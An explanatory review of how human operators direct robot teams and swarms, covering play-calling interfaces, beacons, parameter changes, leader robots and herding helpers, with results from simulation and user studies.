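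Some software may help people understand a robot team even if it doesn't explain every choice. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Stubbs and colleagues in which a simulated "robot proxy" helped operators plan an exploration task and supervised less capable robots for them. People who used the proxy explored more efficiently and understood the robot team's abilities more accurately than those who didn't. That understanding could help an operator recognise a plan the robots can't carry out, but the experiment did not test how people respond to bad recommendations.

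Learning from mistakes may be difficult too, because one play combines many decisions. In one game, people worked with several AI agents and saw the outcome only after a series of decisions. They often failed to identify which decision had caused a poor result. Similarly, an operator whose drones arrive late might not know whether the cause was the choice of play, the vehicle, the route or a setting left at its default. A record of who or what made each choice would make the cause easier to find.

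### What IMPACT's designers learned

IMPACT, the Air Force prototype for base defence, is a more demanding setting than RoboFlag. Its air, ground and sea-surface vehicles differ in what they can do, and one operator can run several unrelated tasks at once.

Calling a play is only part of the operator's work in such a setting. A chat message might report a problem at the base, creating a task with several steps, and the operator may call more than one play to complete it. IMPACT's designers built a display called the Task Manager to track these tasks. It shows each task as an icon, with the most urgent in the top row. In the original version, an icon's outline showed whether the operator, a teammate or both had to complete the task.

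Frost and colleagues reported ratings of the Task Manager from 24 people who used it during simulated base defence. Half worked with a human teammate and half with an automated one, and each teammate had a separate set of vehicles. On a five-point scale, participants rated the display an average of 4.46 for how well it prioritised tasks and 4.42 for how clearly it showed the steps to take. The overall look and feel scored 4.38, and the icons scored 4.04.

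These ratings show that people liked the display, but not that it helped them defend the base. In the NASA experiment, participants rated the camera tools and the plays equally useful, at an average of 6.75 out of 7, even though they attacked armed vehicles correctly about half as often with the tools as with the plays. Frost and colleagues did not compare their display with an alternative, but they suggested testing their redesigned version against the original in a later study.

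The participants' complaints are more informative than the scores. They wanted to see each task's progress without opening a separate window, a clearer link between a task and the plays they had called for it, and a quicker way to see who was responsible for what. All three problems arise after the operator has given the order, so an interface that makes plays easy to start can still leave the operator struggling to remember why each one is running.

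Frost and colleagues changed the display to address each complaint. A bar below each icon now has a section for each step, which fills in when the step is complete. A task and its plays share a colour on every screen. Separate columns show the operator's tasks and shared tasks, and the operator can open more columns for teammates' tasks. Participants had disagreed about whether teammates' tasks should always be visible, but they all wanted to be able to look them up.

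In *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces*, Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues (2021) reviewed IMPACT's design using a set of questions that specialists in military airlift planning had written for designers. They judged that the questions covered the main requirements of a control station for many vehicles, and that designers using them would probably have arrived at several of IMPACT's existing features, including icons for calling plays and displays for comparing plans and following plays in progress. The reviewers had worked on the design themselves, and they did not measure how well operators performed.

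Calhoun and colleagues also said that more complex missions, in which several people and programs work together, would need better two-way communication between operators and software and better ways for operators to redirect the software. The same needs arise when a play does not fit the situation.

Tests with experienced crews would also make the evidence more relevant to real operations. In *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021) tested their approach with expert pilots from the German Air Force. Their planner combines several ways of directing uncrewed vehicles, and they distinguish between assigning tasks to vehicles, working with them as a team and controlling them as a swarm.

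## Steering a swarm by switching behaviours, changing parameters and placing beacons

Because a swarm has no roles for a play to assign, its operator has to influence how the robots react to each other. In their 2015 survey, Kolling and colleagues distinguished four ways of doing so:

| Kind of control | What the operator changes | Example | Which robots respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a behaviour | The rule the robots follow | Switching from "spread out" to "gather" | Every robot that receives the order |
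| Setting parameters | A number in the rule | Increasing the distance between neighbours | Every robot that receives the new value |
| Changing the environment | A real or virtual feature of a place | Placing a beacon that attracts robots | Robots that come close enough to sense it |
| Steering leaders | The movement of a few robots | Flying one drone towards a bridge | The leaders, and then their neighbours through the local rules |

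An operator can combine these methods, for example by placing a beacon that changes a parameter. *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) still discusses four control methods and names remote operation, poor communications and trust as areas that need more research.

### Selecting robots or placing beacons

Choosing a behaviour is the simplest of the four methods. The operator picks an algorithm from a library, and the robots carry it out by themselves, avoiding obstacles and coordinating with each other. According to the 2015 survey, such orders generally place little demand on the communication network. It is difficult for the operator to know which behaviour will produce the result they want, and when to switch.

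With a beacon, the operator assigns a behaviour to a place instead of a group. The beacon is a virtual marker with a location and a range, and any robot that comes within range adopts the behaviour. The beacon stays active until the operator removes it.

In *Human-Swarm Interaction* (2013), Kolling, Sycara and colleagues compared the two methods in an experiment with 32 people, most of them students. Some participants drew a rectangle around a group of simulated robots and gave that group a behaviour. The others could only place beacons. Both methods used the same seven behaviours: stop, go to a point, move away from a point, travel in one direction, wander at random, spread out evenly, and meet at a place the robots work out themselves.

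After 25 minutes of training, each participant carried out seven five-minute missions on five maps. People appeared at random places, about one every four seconds. The robots had to find them, collect information from them and relay it to a base through a chain of other robots. The information lost value while no robot was close enough to collect it, so participants had to spread the swarm widely while keeping it connected.

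Selecting robots worked better. These are the averages for missions with 100 robots:

| Measure | Selecting robots | Placing beacons |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 779 | 627 |
| Instructions given | 56 | 39 |
| Robots affected by each instruction | 10 | 30 |
| Times a robot changed behaviour | 428 | 1,027 |

A mission offered about 1,875 points. Beacon users changed the behaviour of far more robots, but many of the changes seem to have done harm. Those whose beacons affected more robots tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.45. One likely reason is that any robot that wanders into a beacon's range changes its behaviour, whether or not the operator wants it to.

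People also scored lower with larger swarms. Kolling and colleagues varied the swarm from 50 to 200 robots on two of the maps, and made each robot weaker in the larger swarms so that the swarm's overall ability stayed about the same. On their trend lines, the two methods scored almost the same with 50 robots, about 693 points for selection and 686 for beacons. With 200 robots, selection scored about 571 and beacons about 466. Autonomous software scored about the same at every size, so the losses probably came from the difficulty of directing more robots.

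This result complicates the idea of O(1) control, because the effort of a command can stay constant while its results get worse. Participants did not give more instructions to larger swarms, but each instruction affected more robots, so the operator had less precise control.

Kolling and colleagues also compared the participants with software that ran the swarm without an operator. The table shows the share of the available information that each collected with 100 robots:

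| Map | Selecting robots | Placing beacons | Random movement | Random movement, stopping at people | Spreading out and calling neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 49% | 38% | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Two rooms | 38% | 33% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Scattered obstacles | 36% | 31% | 34% | 40% | 60% |
| Rooms and corridors | 35% | 30% | 29% | 30% | 40% |
| Both kinds of obstacle, map unknown | 37% | 34% | 35% | 33% | 61% |

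The robots started out moving randomly, so the third column of results shows what would have happened if the operator had done nothing. On open ground, doing nothing would have beaten the average participant by a wide margin. Obstacles reduced participants' performance less than that of the random-movement software, but the best software still outperformed participants on every map.

The comparison puts the participants at a disadvantage. Kolling and colleagues wrote some of the software specifically for this task, but deliberately gave people only general behaviours because designers of real systems cannot foresee every mission. A beacon user would have needed about 225 actions in five minutes to copy the software that stopped at each person. In a real search, someone may also have to look at the video and judge whether the robot has found a person. Practice also helps. On open ground, two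 experienced operators who had helped to program the system collected 72% of the information by selecting robots and 55% with beacons.

The experiment is good evidence that beginners should select robots when events are scattered and change quickly, but weaker evidence about jobs tied to one place. A row of beacons could guide every arriving robot around an obstacle, whereas an operator who selects robots would have to give each new group the same orders. Operators can also use beacons without knowing where the robots are, because a transmitter can broadcast to an area. But a badly placed beacon keeps causing trouble until somebody removes it, and Kolling and colleagues suspected that operators need more training to use beacons.

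Operators may not have to choose a single degree of control. In an experiment described in the 2015 survey, people could let an algorithm spread the swarm over open space or send selected groups to waypoints. They did best when they used both, just as the RoboFlag players did best with both plays and waypoints.

Once an operator divides a swarm into independent groups, the fan-out limit applies to the number of groups. Robots in neighbouring groups may keep reacting to each other. A group told to gather could pull in members of a group told to spread out, and the operator would then have to manage that conflict as well.

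### Virtual pheromones and drawn targets

Ants lay trails of chemicals called pheromones, which other ants follow and which fade unless more ants renew them. Robots can use virtual marks in a similar way, storing them on a shared map or passing them to each other by radio. An operator can add marks to attract robots to a place or keep them away.

In their survey, Kolling and colleagues cite a demonstration in which operators used virtual pheromones to control up to 50,000 simulated robots. This is possible because the operator marks places instead of addressing individual robots, so the operator's work depends mainly on the size and complexity of the area. The demonstration established how many robots the method can reach in a simulation, but not how well they did a job. The survey also mentions a study of patrol and pursuit that reported difficulties in working with a pheromone-controlled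 swarm.

Another system in the survey uses the marks to carry information both ways between the robots and a rescuer. Robots spread through a building, and when one finds a victim, the news passes from robot to robot as a virtual pheromone. The rescuer sees the combined information on a head-mounted display and can use a handheld device to add marks that influence nearby robots. The rescuer needs a link only to the robots close by, not to the whole swarm.

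In *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control* (Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues, 2022), the operator draws attractive and repellent areas on a touchscreen. Robots spend more time in the attractive areas and avoid the repellent ones. The software compares where the swarm has recently been with where the operator wants it to be, and each robot moves to reduce the difference. Swarms of 6, 12 and 24 simulated robots all settled into the same drawn patterns.

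Meyer and colleagues built the system for a game in which players capture each other's robots, so the size of a swarm can change at any moment. A captured robot immediately starts following its new owner's latest drawing, without an order from the player. A search team that loses drones could benefit in the same way, since the remaining drones would keep covering the area. The demonstration did not measure how well different operators performed.

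### How local rules produce a pattern

Changing a parameter allows finer adjustments than switching between whole behaviours, but the effect on the group is harder to predict. A model from biology shows why. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2002), in *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups*, simulated fish schools and bird flocks by surrounding each animal with three nested zones. Researchers have since used the model for robots. For example, *Human-guided Swarms* (2024) uses it for a simulated swarm that a person influences in virtual reality.

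Let u be an arrow of length 1 that points from a robot to one of its neighbours, and let h be an arrow of length 1 that points in the neighbour's direction of travel. The robot works out its new direction, d, by adding up the arrows for the neighbours in each zone:

- **Repulsion (inner zone):** d = −Σu. The robot turns away from neighbours that are too close. This rule comes first, so if the inner zone contains anyone, the robot ignores the other two zones.
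- **Orientation (middle zone):** d = Σh. The robot turns to travel in the same direction as these neighbours.
- **Attraction (outer zone):** d = Σu. The robot turns towards these neighbours.

If the middle and outer zones both contain neighbours, the robot averages the two results. If no zone contains neighbours, it keeps moving in the same direction.

Suppose a drone's inner zone ends at 1 metre, its middle zone at 3 metres and its outer zone at 14 metres. One neighbour is 2 metres away and flying north, and another is 10 metres to the east. The orientation rule gives north and the attraction rule gives east, so the drone turns north-east. If a third drone comes within 1 metre, the first drone turns directly away from it and ignores the other two until no drone is within 1 metre.

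Couzin and colleagues also limited how fast each animal could turn, added small random errors, and gave it a blind area behind. They then varied the width of the zones and found four patterns:

- With little or no orientation zone, the group forms a loose cluster, like a cloud of midges. Its members stay together but head in all directions.
- With a narrow orientation zone and a wide attraction zone, the group forms a ring and circles around an empty centre.
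- With a wider orientation zone, the group travels in one direction, although its members still change places.
- With a very wide orientation zone, the group travels in almost straight lines and its members hardly change places.

Two measures distinguish these patterns, and both run from 0 to 1. Alignment is the length of the average of the members' direction arrows. It is 1 when all members head the same way and close to 0 in a ring, where members on opposite sides travel in opposite directions. Rotation measures how consistently the members circle the group's centre. It is high in a ring and low in the other three patterns.

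An operator could change this one number to make a group of drones circle over a building or fly to the next one, but its effect also depends on other conditions. In the simulations, the range of settings that produced a ring shrank as the group got smaller, so a swarm that loses members might stop circling even if the setting stays the same. The faster the simulated animals turned, the narrower the zones at which the group switched patterns. When each animal could see only about 230 degrees around itself, groups commonly broke up at every setting.

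### Why the same setting can give different results

The pattern also depends on what the group was doing before. Couzin and colleagues tested this by widening the orientation zone in small steps and then narrowing it again. They kept each setting for 2,000 time steps, or 200 seconds of simulated time, and repeated the test 15 times. The inner zone had a radius of 1 and the outer zone a radius of 14.

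| Outer radius of the orientation zone | Pattern while widening | Pattern while narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | Loose cluster | Loose cluster |
| About 1.5 to 2.5 | Ring | Parallel travel |
| Above 2.5 | Parallel travel | Parallel travel |

At a radius of 2, the group circled if it had started as a loose cluster but kept moving straight if its members had been travelling in parallel. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. Couzin and colleagues described it as a collective memory, although no animal in the simulation had a record of the group's past behaviour.

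This is probably because each robot can see so little of the group. Its nearest neighbours travel in almost the same direction as it does, whether the group is moving in a ring or in parallel. Under the orientation rule, the robot keeps matching their direction, which tends to preserve whichever pattern already exists. In a later review, Couzin (2009) stated more generally that several stable group patterns can exist under exactly the same individual rules.

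An operator whose drones are flying in parallel therefore can't make them circle just by setting the radius to 2. In Couzin and colleagues' simulation, the operator would first have to reduce the radius to about 1, wait for the formation to break up into a loose cluster, and then increase it again. These extra steps could be dangerous near buildings. The operator also needs to know the current pattern, so displaying only the current setting is not enough.

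Brown, Kerman and Goodrich (2014), in *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*, found an even stronger effect in a similar model with 100 simulated robots. They started the robots at random positions and headings and ran 100 simulations at each setting. With an orientation radius of 8, about half of the swarms formed a ring and half a flock that travelled together. When they gradually narrowed the zone around an existing flock, it never became a ring. (Their rules differ from Couzin's, so the radii in the two models are not comparable.)

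### Whether operators can use such settings

In 2015, Kolling and colleagues wrote that nobody had used parameter changes to let a person switch a swarm between such patterns. They found only a few systems with adjustable parameters, and no detailed tests with operators. One system let the operator set the swarm's radius and the maximum distance between robots. Another gave simulated drones a "personality" with settings such as conformity, which affected whether a drone followed the operator's hints about where to find targets.

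Brown and colleagues did not test people either. They used a scripted stand-in for an ideal operator, which kept the zones fixed and pushed the swarm from one pattern to the other by influencing some of its members. *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* (Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, 2016) later added a study in which people managed several swarms at once. This work also relied on finding one setting at which both patterns are stable and then nudging the swarm between them, so it doesn't show whether people could switch the pattern by adjusting the zones.

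Real drones can change pattern in this way. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) describes outdoor flights in which how strongly the drones reacted to each other determined the swarm's pattern. A swarm could fly to a site in a stable formation, then switch to a more responsive one to explore or avoid a threat. But the aim was for the drones to make the change themselves, and the work did not test an operator.

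The best evidence that people can change a swarm's parameters during a task comes from *Fluidic Body* (Eguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026), which uses more familiar settings. It treats each robot as a particle in a virtual fluid. The fluid's viscosity, or thickness, determines how strongly robots match their neighbours' speed and direction, and its density determines how closely they pack together.

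A camera tracks the operator's hand. Opening the hand lowers both settings, so the swarm softens and can flow around obstacles. Closing it raises both, and the robots pack into a firm mass that can push things. The outline of the hand marks the area for the robots to fill, and raising the hand spreads them out.

Eguchi and colleagues first ran 50 automated trials of each setting on each of two tasks, and compared the results with a standard method of avoiding collisions:

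| Method | Brought every robot past the obstacles | Pushed an object to its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Soft fluid | 98% | 36% |
| Hard fluid | 70% | 100% |
| Standard collision avoidance | 16% | 100% |

Neither fluid setting was reliable at both tasks, so the benefit depended on whether a person could switch settings at the right time. In virtual reality, 17 people each steered 16 simulated robots, once with the fluid and once with the standard method, which assigned one robot to each joint of the hand. The hardest task was to push an object out of the way and then bring every robot through the gap within two minutes. All 17 people succeeded with the fluid, but only 8 did with the standard method. On average, they rated their workload at 30 out of 100 with the fluid and 63 with the standard method. On the two simpler tasks, avoiding obstacles and pushing, the methods did not differ significantly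 in completion time or workload.

Participants said the fluid let them think about where the swarm was going instead of watching individual robots. With the standard method, robots got caught on obstacles, and moving the hand to free them sometimes pushed others out of place. Participants had been told how to switch settings but not when. They chose the soft setting for obstacles and the hard one for pushing, which were the better choices according to the automated trials.

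Eguchi and colleagues acknowledged that some of the advantage might come from having any adjustable setting, rather than from the fluid, because the standard method's settings were fixed. The comparison to a fluid probably helps too, since most people can guess what a thicker fluid will do, but few would guess that widening an orientation zone turns a cluster into a ring.

The system also relies on more central control than a typical swarm. Its software plans a route across the whole area and needs the positions of the robots and obstacles. When 88 conference visitors tried it with physical robots on a table, an overhead projector provided the robots' positions. A team of drones in a damaged building would have much less reliable information about its position and surroundings. The visitors generally agreed that their hand controlled the swarm, but their most common complaint was the delay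 before the swarm responded.

Eguchi and colleagues expect the hand to do the same work for any number of robots, but they say they have not shown this, and they used 16 robots in every test. The 2013 experiment with selection and beacons is a reason for caution, because participants gave about as many instructions to 200 robots as to 50 and got worse results with 200.

### One signal for every robot

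When an operator changes a parameter for a whole swarm, every robot receives the same message. Some robots may be too small to receive individual commands. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, Becker, Ertel and McLurkin studied how people steer large swarms of simple robots. They had in mind microscopic machines that could deliver materials, assemble parts or assist in surgery. They ran the study online because laboratory experiments had few participants and were hard to repeat, and the hardware often failed.

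What one signal can achieve depends on how the robots respond to it. Suppose the signal directly moves every robot 10 metres north. Two robots that were 3 metres apart are still 3 metres apart afterwards. In general, if a signal moves robots from positions x₁ and x₂ to x₁ + s and x₂ + s, the distance between them doesn't change, because

(x₁ + s) − (x₂ + s) = x₁ − x₂

On open ground, then, no sequence of such moves can gather identical robots, spread them out or send half of them somewhere else. Obstacles make more possible. For example, the operator can bunch the group together by driving it against a wall, where the robots in front stop while the others catch up.

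Robots that can sense their surroundings can do more with a shared signal, because each can respond according to where it is. If all the robots are told to go to a bridge, those north of it move south and those south of it move north, so the group gathers. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment in which an operator used a joystick to broadcast a direction and speed to the whole swarm, while the robots kept their distance from each other and from obstacles. The joystick pushed back with the average force that the obstacles exerted on the robots. Operators controlled the swarm better and found more targets with this feedback.

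A shared signal can produce detailed formations. In *A Low-complexity Brain-computer Interface for High-complexity Robot Swarm Control* (2022), Canal, Diaz-Mercado and colleagues combined five horizontal positions, two vertical positions, three shapes and two sizes into 60 formations, which they arranged in a fixed order, like words in a dictionary. The swarm showed the formation in the middle of the list, and the operator imagined moving the left or right hand to indicate whether the desired formation came before or after it. Software read the answer from electrodes on the scalp and broadcast the next formation, and the robots worked out their own places in it.

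Six correct answers are enough to choose among 60 formations, because each answer halves the list and 2⁶ = 64. The software assigns probabilities to the formations instead of ruling them out, so it can recover from a wrong answer. In an online test of the ordering alone, 150 people compared pairs of shapes by clicking, with a median accuracy of 99.3%. The number of answers needed depends on the length of the list, not the number of robots, but the operator can choose only formations a designer has listed.

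A shared signal still can't give different jobs to robots that are identical and in the same situation. The operator has to add a condition, such as "robots east of the river, search the farm", or address a group by name.

Broadcasting to every robot also makes the swarm depend on a central operator and a radio link that reaches them all. Brown and colleagues considered this a drawback of changing the orientation zone, because a swarm should withstand the failure of any one part. They preferred to influence only some of the robots and let the effect spread through the local rules.

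## Steering a swarm through leader robots

An operator who steers a single leader needs a radio link only to that robot. In a small user study described in Kolling and colleagues' 2015 survey, swarms with a steered leader were significantly better at finding radiation sources than fully autonomous swarms. Another project in the survey tested leaders on real robots and in simulation. The method worked reasonably well with larger swarms, at least in a search without obstacles. How far and how quickly a leader's influence spreads depends on which robots react to which.

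### How the leader's movement spreads

In the simplest model, the robots are spread along a road, and each follower moves towards the average position of its neighbours. Rahmani, Ji and colleagues (2009), in *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective*, analysed this rule:

v = Σ(xⱼ − x)

Here x is the follower's position, v is its velocity, and xⱼ is the position of each neighbour, including the leader if the follower can sense it. A follower at 0 metres with neighbours at 4 and 10 metres sets off at 4 + 10 = 14 metres per unit of time, slows as it gets closer, and stops at their average, 7 metres. The length of a time unit depends on how strongly the robots react. The rule does not apply to the leader, which goes where the operator sends it. On open ground, the same rule applies separately to the north–south and east–west directions.

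The smallest interesting case has three robots. Suppose the leader, at position u, is at one end of a chain, followed by robot A at position a and robot B at position b. A senses the leader and B, but B senses only A:

- A's velocity = (u − a) + (b − a)
- B's velocity = a − b

B reacts only to A, so it lags behind, and the operator can use this lag to separate the two. Suppose both followers start at 0 and the operator wants A at 1 metre while B is at 0. The leader can start 2 metres behind them and move so that its position at time t is −2 + 8t² + t³. The leader first draws both followers backwards, then pulls A forward ahead of B. At t = 1, A is at 1 metre, B is back at 0, and the leader is at 7 metres.

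With other movements, the leader can bring A and B to any two positions at a chosen moment. They won't stay there, because B is still moving towards A. If the leader stops, both followers gather around it.

Now put the leader between A and B, so that each follower senses only the leader:

- A's velocity = u − a
- B's velocity = u − b

Subtracting one from the other gives the rate at which the gap between the followers changes, −(a − b). The leader's position cancels out, so the operator cannot influence the gap. Followers that start 10 metres apart will be 3.7 metres apart after one unit of time and 1.4 metres apart after two.

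Engineers call a group controllable if the leader can bring the followers from any starting positions to any chosen positions. Rahmani and colleagues proved that a group with one leader is uncontrollable if some of its followers can swap places without changing the pattern of links, as A and B can when the leader is between them. A ring with one leader always has this symmetry, because the followers on the leader's left mirror those on its right. If every robot senses every other robot, all the followers are interchangeable, and the operator would have to steer all but one robot to gain full control.

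A chain of robots led from one end is controllable. But a group can lack symmetry and still be uncontrollable. Rahmani and colleagues showed this with an asymmetric group of followers, all linked to the leader.

Operators often don't need this much control. If a single leader stops, all the followers gather around it as long as the network is connected, even if the group is symmetric. Symmetry becomes a problem when followers have to go to different places, such as opposite sides of a building. The operator must then add another leader or give some robots separate orders.

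### Why the response can be slow

Moving one leader takes the same effort for any number of followers, but the followers may take a long time to respond. Suppose the leader at the end of a chain moves to a new place and stops. The followers' remaining distance from it is a mixture of parts that shrink at different rates. The time constant of the slowest part, meaning the time it takes to shrink by 63%, is

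1/(2 − 2 cos(π/(2n + 1)))

where n is the number of followers and the angle is in radians.

| Followers in the chain | Slowest time constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 44.8 |
| 20 | 170 |

Doubling the number of followers in a long chain makes it take almost four times as long to respond. If one unit of time is a second, a chain of ten followers takes about 45 seconds to cover most of the distance and more than two minutes to cover 95% of it.

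A leader in the middle of three robots has a time constant of 1, compared with 2.6 at the end. The middle position therefore gives a faster response, but it also prevents the operator from separating the followers. Rahmani and colleagues describe the same trade-off for larger groups, where a leader with many links gathers the group faster but the extra links make symmetry more likely.

In theory, the leader of a controllable group can gather it as quickly as the operator likes by moving far past the destination to pull harder, but the proof sets no limit on the leader's distance or speed. In the three-robot example, the leader had to travel 9 metres in one unit of time to put 1 metre between its followers, so a real robot would soon reach its top speed. An operator who sees no response may also give another command too soon. Some swarms do better if the operator waits, a property called neglect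 benevolence.

### Attracting, chasing or joining the swarm

A robot can also influence a swarm by driving it away or by moving as one of its members. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* (Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues, 2011) compared three kinds of influential robot in simulation. Leaders attract the other robots, predators repel them, and stakeholders head for a goal while reacting to their neighbours. Many of the tests used Couzin's three-zone model.

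In two-minute runs with a person steering, ordinary robots were under a leader's influence about 75% of the time, but under a predator's less than a third of the time. This is because robots move towards a nearby leader, which keeps them within its range, but scatter from a predator. The swarm also collected more food with a leader, and the operator found the leader easier to use. The percentages are rough because they come from a few trials with one person, but the explanation should apply more widely.

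Predators can still be useful for splitting a group between two jobs or keeping it away from a dangerous place. In another test, Goodrich and colleagues had one operator direct 100 simulated fish to eat food placed in four layouts, using either a predator or broadcast settings that made the fish spread out. Broadcasting was faster in every layout, but it took much longer when the food was in a few large piles. Times with the predator changed little across layouts, because it could keep a school of fish at one pile.

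Leaders can also make a swarm less dependent on the operator's radio. Goodrich and colleagues had two operators direct 100 simulated robots while up to 99% of the operators' messages were lost. In one version, the operators gave orders to as many as ten leader robots. In the other, they dragged a virtual leader across a map, and the system had to keep broadcasting its influence to the robots nearby. The leader robots did better at every level of message loss, and their performance fell less as losses increased. Once a leader robot received an order, it could carry it out and attract its neighbours by itself, whereas robots that missed a message from the virtual leader went back to repelling each other. The simulation assumed perfect links between robots, so the advantage might be smaller where those links also fail.

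Stakeholders did best in tests where ordinary robots gave no special priority to leaders. In groups of about 50, one or two leaders or stakeholders made little difference. Three began to shift the group, and both kinds worked about equally well. With five or more, stakeholders brought the group closer to the goal, and more consistently, than leaders did. Leaders could reach the goal and leave the others behind, especially when the group was circling in a ring. The measure of success included the leaders' own positions, which favoured the leaders, so the stakeholders' real advantage was probably larger.

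No person steered the robots in this comparison, and the goal never moved. Goodrich and colleagues expected stakeholders to have trouble following a moving target. An operator would also have less precise control over a stakeholder, because its neighbours pull on it too. Rincon, Karagüzel and colleagues (2024) later used a similar mixture for exploration. In *Collective Random Walks of Flocking Agents Through Emergent Implicit Leadership*, leaders emerge through local sensing and combine a randomly generated direction with the pull of their neighbours.

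Enough leaders can change a swarm's pattern even when the robots' settings stay the same. Goodrich and colleagues gave a ring of 80 robots an unlimited attraction range and added 30 or 50 leaders that moved more slowly than the robots. When the ring fell behind, the robots stopped circling, travelled together in one direction until they caught up with the leaders, and then formed a ring again. An operator could move a circling swarm this way, but would need a very large number of leaders.

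### Which robots can sense the leader

A leader's reach also depends on which robots count as neighbours. Haque, McGowan and colleagues (2018), in *Communication Model-Task Pairing in Artificial Swarm Design*, simulated swarms of 50, 100 and 200 robots following one leader that wandered at random. They compared three definitions of a neighbour:

| Who counts as a neighbour | Share of the swarm that ever followed the leader, directly or through others | Average time each robot followed the leader, out of 2,000 steps |
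|---|---|---|
| Every robot within a short, fixed distance | 26% | 154 steps |
| The nearest seven robots | 39% | 106 steps |
| Every robot in view, up to a long distance | 94% | 6 steps |

Robots that could see a long way spread the leader's influence to almost the whole swarm, but they repeatedly lost the leader. With the short, fixed distance, the swarm tended to break into stable clusters, one of which usually kept the leader. An operator who wants a small detachment to stay with a leader might therefore prefer the short distance, while a longer one is better for reaching the whole swarm. Haque and colleagues did not test human operators, who might have slowed the leader down when followers lost it.

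A swarm is more likely to stay together when each member reacts to a fixed number of neighbours. In Goodrich and colleagues' simulations without a leader, about 79% of such groups (a slight overestimate) were still connected after 30 seconds, compared with 35% of groups whose members reacted to neighbours within fixed distances. The groups that used a fixed number of neighbours were less versatile, since they almost always travelled in one direction and never formed rings.

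### Copying the leader or averaging neighbours

With explicit leadership, followers recognise the leader robot and give its movement priority. With tacit leadership, they treat it like any other neighbour, so it influences them only by shifting the average.

In *Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms*, Walker, Amraii and colleagues (2013) tested an explicit method, flooding, and a tacit one, consensus. In flooding, each robot copies the speed and direction of the leader, or of the first neighbour that has already done so. A command can therefore pass down a chain of ten followers in ten relays. In consensus, each robot matches the average speed and direction of all the neighbours it senses. This resembles the follower equation, which explains why the response can be slow.

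People steered the swarm significantly more effectively with flooding than with consensus. Consensus kept the swarm more cohesive and better connected, and had some advantages at lower speeds. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Leadership in Influencing the Behavior of Swarms*, Amraii, Walker and colleagues (2014) also found that flooding moved a swarm between goal points more effectively. In their simulations without operators, the robots took much longer to reach agreement with consensus.

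Kolling and colleagues report that explicit leadership performed better overall, but that the tacit method performed better when sensing errors were large. A likely explanation is that averaging neighbours' directions reduces these errors, while copying a direction from robot to robot accumulates them. Suppose each robot typically misreads a neighbour's direction by 12 degrees, and the errors are independent. Averaging nine neighbours reduces the typical error to 12/√9 = 4 degrees. Copying adds a new error at each relay, so after four relays the typical error is 12 × √4 = 24 degrees.

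The experiments only partly support this explanation. In Amraii and colleagues' simulations, flooding was slightly more sensitive to errors, but when people steered the swarm, errors harmed both methods equally. One possible reason is that a person can see the swarm drifting and correct its course. But in Walker, Amraii and colleagues' (2014) *Control of Swarms with Multiple Leader Agents*, errors harmed flooding more. Errors also did more harm when there were fewer leaders and commands had to pass through more relays, as the explanation predicts.

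Explicit leadership still performed better overall in *Control of swarms with multiple leader agents*, so it seems the better default. Tacit leadership responds more slowly, but it may be the better choice when sensors are poor or when keeping the swarm together matters more than speed.

### Choosing new leaders as the swarm moves

A robot that starts in a good position to lead may end up at the edge of the swarm or lose contact with it. In *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders*, Walker, Amraii and colleagues (2014) therefore had software choose new leaders during the mission. They adapted random competition clustering, a method that wireless sensor networks use to select a coordinator for each cluster of sensors.

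The software limits the number of links, or hops, between any robot and its nearest leader. With a one-hop guarantee, every follower has a leader as a direct neighbour. A looser guarantee requires fewer leaders. A line of 15 robots needs at least five leaders for a one-hop guarantee, three for a two-hop guarantee and two for a four-hop guarantee.

The operators had to move the swarm to goal areas that appeared during the mission. They reached far fewer goals with a two-hop guarantee than with a one-hop guarantee, but three hops made no significant further difference. *Control of Swarms with Multiple Leader Agents* extended the test to four hops and again found no significant difference beyond two. If a designer can't give every robot a leader as a neighbour, a few well-spaced leaders may therefore do almost as well as a larger number. Extra leaders are more valuable when sensing is poor,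 because sensing errors cause more trouble when leaders are sparse.

Steering each leader separately would again take O(n) effort. Sending a single command to all the leaders avoids this, but then they can't take their followers to different places.

A person standing near the robots can choose a leader by looking at it. In a system that Kolling and colleagues describe, each robot used face detection to score how directly the person was looking at it, and the robots elected the one with the highest score. The person then commanded it with gestures. Early tests were encouraging, but the robots were only 1 to 4 metres away, and it was unclear whether the method would work over longer distances.

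### A robot sheepdog

Some swarms, such as a flock of birds near an airport, have no members that an operator can command. The operator can still influence such a swarm with a robot that its members avoid, much as a shepherd moves sheep with a dog. The robot is a predator in Goodrich and colleagues' sense, but software can do some of the chasing.

*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) compared two ways of controlling such a helper. In virtual reality, 24 people tried to drive 25 simulated swarm members into a pen within 90 seconds. In one condition, they steered the helper directly with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons for ready-made moves (circle left, circle right, drive the swarm towards the pen, and stop), which worked like small plays for a single robot.

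To drive the swarm, the software drew a boundary around it, estimated its centre and sent the helper behind it, on the side away from the pen. Suppose the centre is 50 metres west of the pen, the farthest corner of the boundary is 12 metres from the centre, and the helper should stay a further 3 metres away. The helper goes 12 + 3 = 15 metres west of the centre. The software keeps updating that position as the swarm moves away from the helper and towards the pen.

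| Measure | Ready-made moves | Direct steering |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of members in the pen, out of 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Workload rating, on a 21-point scale | 9.66 | 11.87 |
| People who preferred the method | 14 | 10 |

The ready-made moves doubled the average score and modestly reduced workload. Part of their advantage came from the software knowing the exact position of the pen and of every swarm member. The field was also flat and had no obstacles. In a real flock, some animals would hide others from view, so the helper would have a less accurate boundary.

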